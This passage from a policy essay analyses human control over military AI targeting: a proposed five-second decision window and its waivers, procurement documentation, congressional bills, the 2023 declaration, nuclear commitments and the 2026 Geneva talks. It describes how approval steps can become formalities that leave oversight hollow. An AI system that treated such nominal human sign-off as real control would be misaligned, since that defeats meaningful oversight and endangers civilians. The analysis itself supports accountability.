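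The paper also argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation, which counts against its own proposed minimum of five seconds. Its example is the crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. ARI says the crew had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry found that it had about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the case is even stronger evidence against relying on a minimum time, because the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired.

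ARI argues that training and better displays can have no effect without the five-second delay, though it does not claim that the delay would guarantee good judgment. The delay would also require commanders to justify removing a person, whereas critics now have to justify keeping one. It would slow some attacks only modestly. An officer approving targets for a hundred drones, at five seconds each, would finish in eight minutes and 20 seconds.

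A five-second "minimum decision window" could mean that the weapon still waits for approval after five seconds, or that it then fires unless someone has objected. ARI intends the weapon to wait, because it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, but Congress would have to specify which rule applies.

The waiver could matter more than the rule. A drone that has lost the link to its operator cannot receive a human decision, and ARI accepts that jamming is the strongest military reason for autonomy. If commanders waive the rule whenever they expect jamming, it would rarely apply in a war against a capable enemy. Congress could limit this by making each waiver cover only one operation and requiring commanders to report what the weapons hit.

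ARI's second proposal gets less attention but would cover more systems, because it could apply to Maven as well as to weapons. To win a Pentagon contract, a company would have to show that its system was robust and that people could understand and oversee it. A standard document would list gaps in the training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. An officer in a snowy country could learn from it that nobody had tested the software on snow-covered clinics, which would help her more than a compulsory pause.

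### What Congress has done

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other research and advocacy organisations, including Steven Feldstein, the former official who has criticised the speed of the Iran campaign. Oliverio reported the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. The commission can draw attention to a problem but cannot write legislation. None of the listed witnesses represented the Pentagon.

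*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress can compel answers. It could ask what share of false target nominations reviewers catch.

So far, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. Besides the notices of waivers, the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress could learn from these notices and reports that the Pentagon had weakened the standard of human judgment, but it would need to pass a new law to restore it.

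Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a stricter bill, the AI Guardrails Act, in March 2026. It would prevent the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, and would restrict domestic surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. It has not become law. A Senate panel has separately approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they will not be binding unless both houses pass them and the president signs them or Congress overrides a veto.

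A bill that requires "human authorisation" would still need to define the term, because one signature on a list of 300 targets is authorisation in the ordinary sense. Lawmakers could require approval of each target, or require the approving officer to confirm that someone has checked the evidence independently of the software. The second rule would be harder to enforce, but it comes closer to what Article 57 already requires.

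### The 2023 declaration and nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on unenforceable principles than on binding rules. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. The endorsing states pledge to train personnel to recognise automation bias, to have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

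The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it applies to software like Maven, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover. The endorsing states probably found this breadth easy to accept because the declaration creates no legal obligation and no body to check compliance. Even voluntary principles can lose support. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to join a further declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain.

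The first version of the 2023 declaration called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final version omitted this, but several nuclear powers have made the commitment separately. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment the same year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

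The word "informing" makes the American promise unusually broad. It covers the officer who judges whether a radar warning is real as well as the president who gives the order. Congress's defence authorisation act for 2025 is harder to undo than a president's promise, but its language is narrower. It makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. That principle applies more to carrying out an order than to the warning that prompted it.

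Governments can more easily agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons than of drones. Very few people can order the use of nuclear weapons, every nuclear power fears an accidental launch, and an automatic launch system would offer little advantage that a government would admit to wanting. By contrast, an army that lets drones choose their own targets may win a battle it would otherwise lose to jamming.

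### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group has been preparing a text, and by 2025 its working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested ways to achieve this, such as limiting a weapon's targets and where and how long it operates.

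The group adopted a report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls it heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in closed meetings and corridors, but his account is the fullest public description of how the wording changed at the review conference that November.

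The conference began badly when Russia blocked its agenda on the Monday. A clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last day and night, its supporters accepted one weaker version after another:

1. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand.
2. During the night, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
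3. At about 2 am on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. By 3.30 am, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after the text no longer included a commitment to a treaty, and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Under the final wording, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be legally binding.

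The legal news service Jurist reports each side's reasons. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. The majority replied that governments had not written the existing law with automated targeting in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

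Russia's argument has some merit, because the existing duties apply to every weapon. But states disagree about whether those duties require a person to judge each attack, and a new protocol could settle that. The difficulty of verification is a better reason to doubt a protocol. Inspectors can count missiles, but a change of settings can make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous. A state that kept its promise could not easily prove that it had complied, and it might suspect that its rivals had not. Mandatory records of each approval could help, though few armed forces would show them to an enemy.

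Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni is partly right, because the group now has two years and an instruction to produce something. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

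Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also start negotiations by majority vote. A treaty made this way could be stricter and be finished sooner, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries building the most capable autonomous weapons would probably stay out. It might still influence them if their allies refused to host such weapons or fight alongside them.

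Neither route would cover most targeting software. The Geneva talks concern autonomous weapons, so decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender fall outside them as long as a person approves each strike. A protocol limited to autonomous weapons could encourage governments to add an approval step for appearances. A state could assign an officer to approve each of a prohibited drone system's 189 nominations on a screen, then declare that the system complied. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time she must have.
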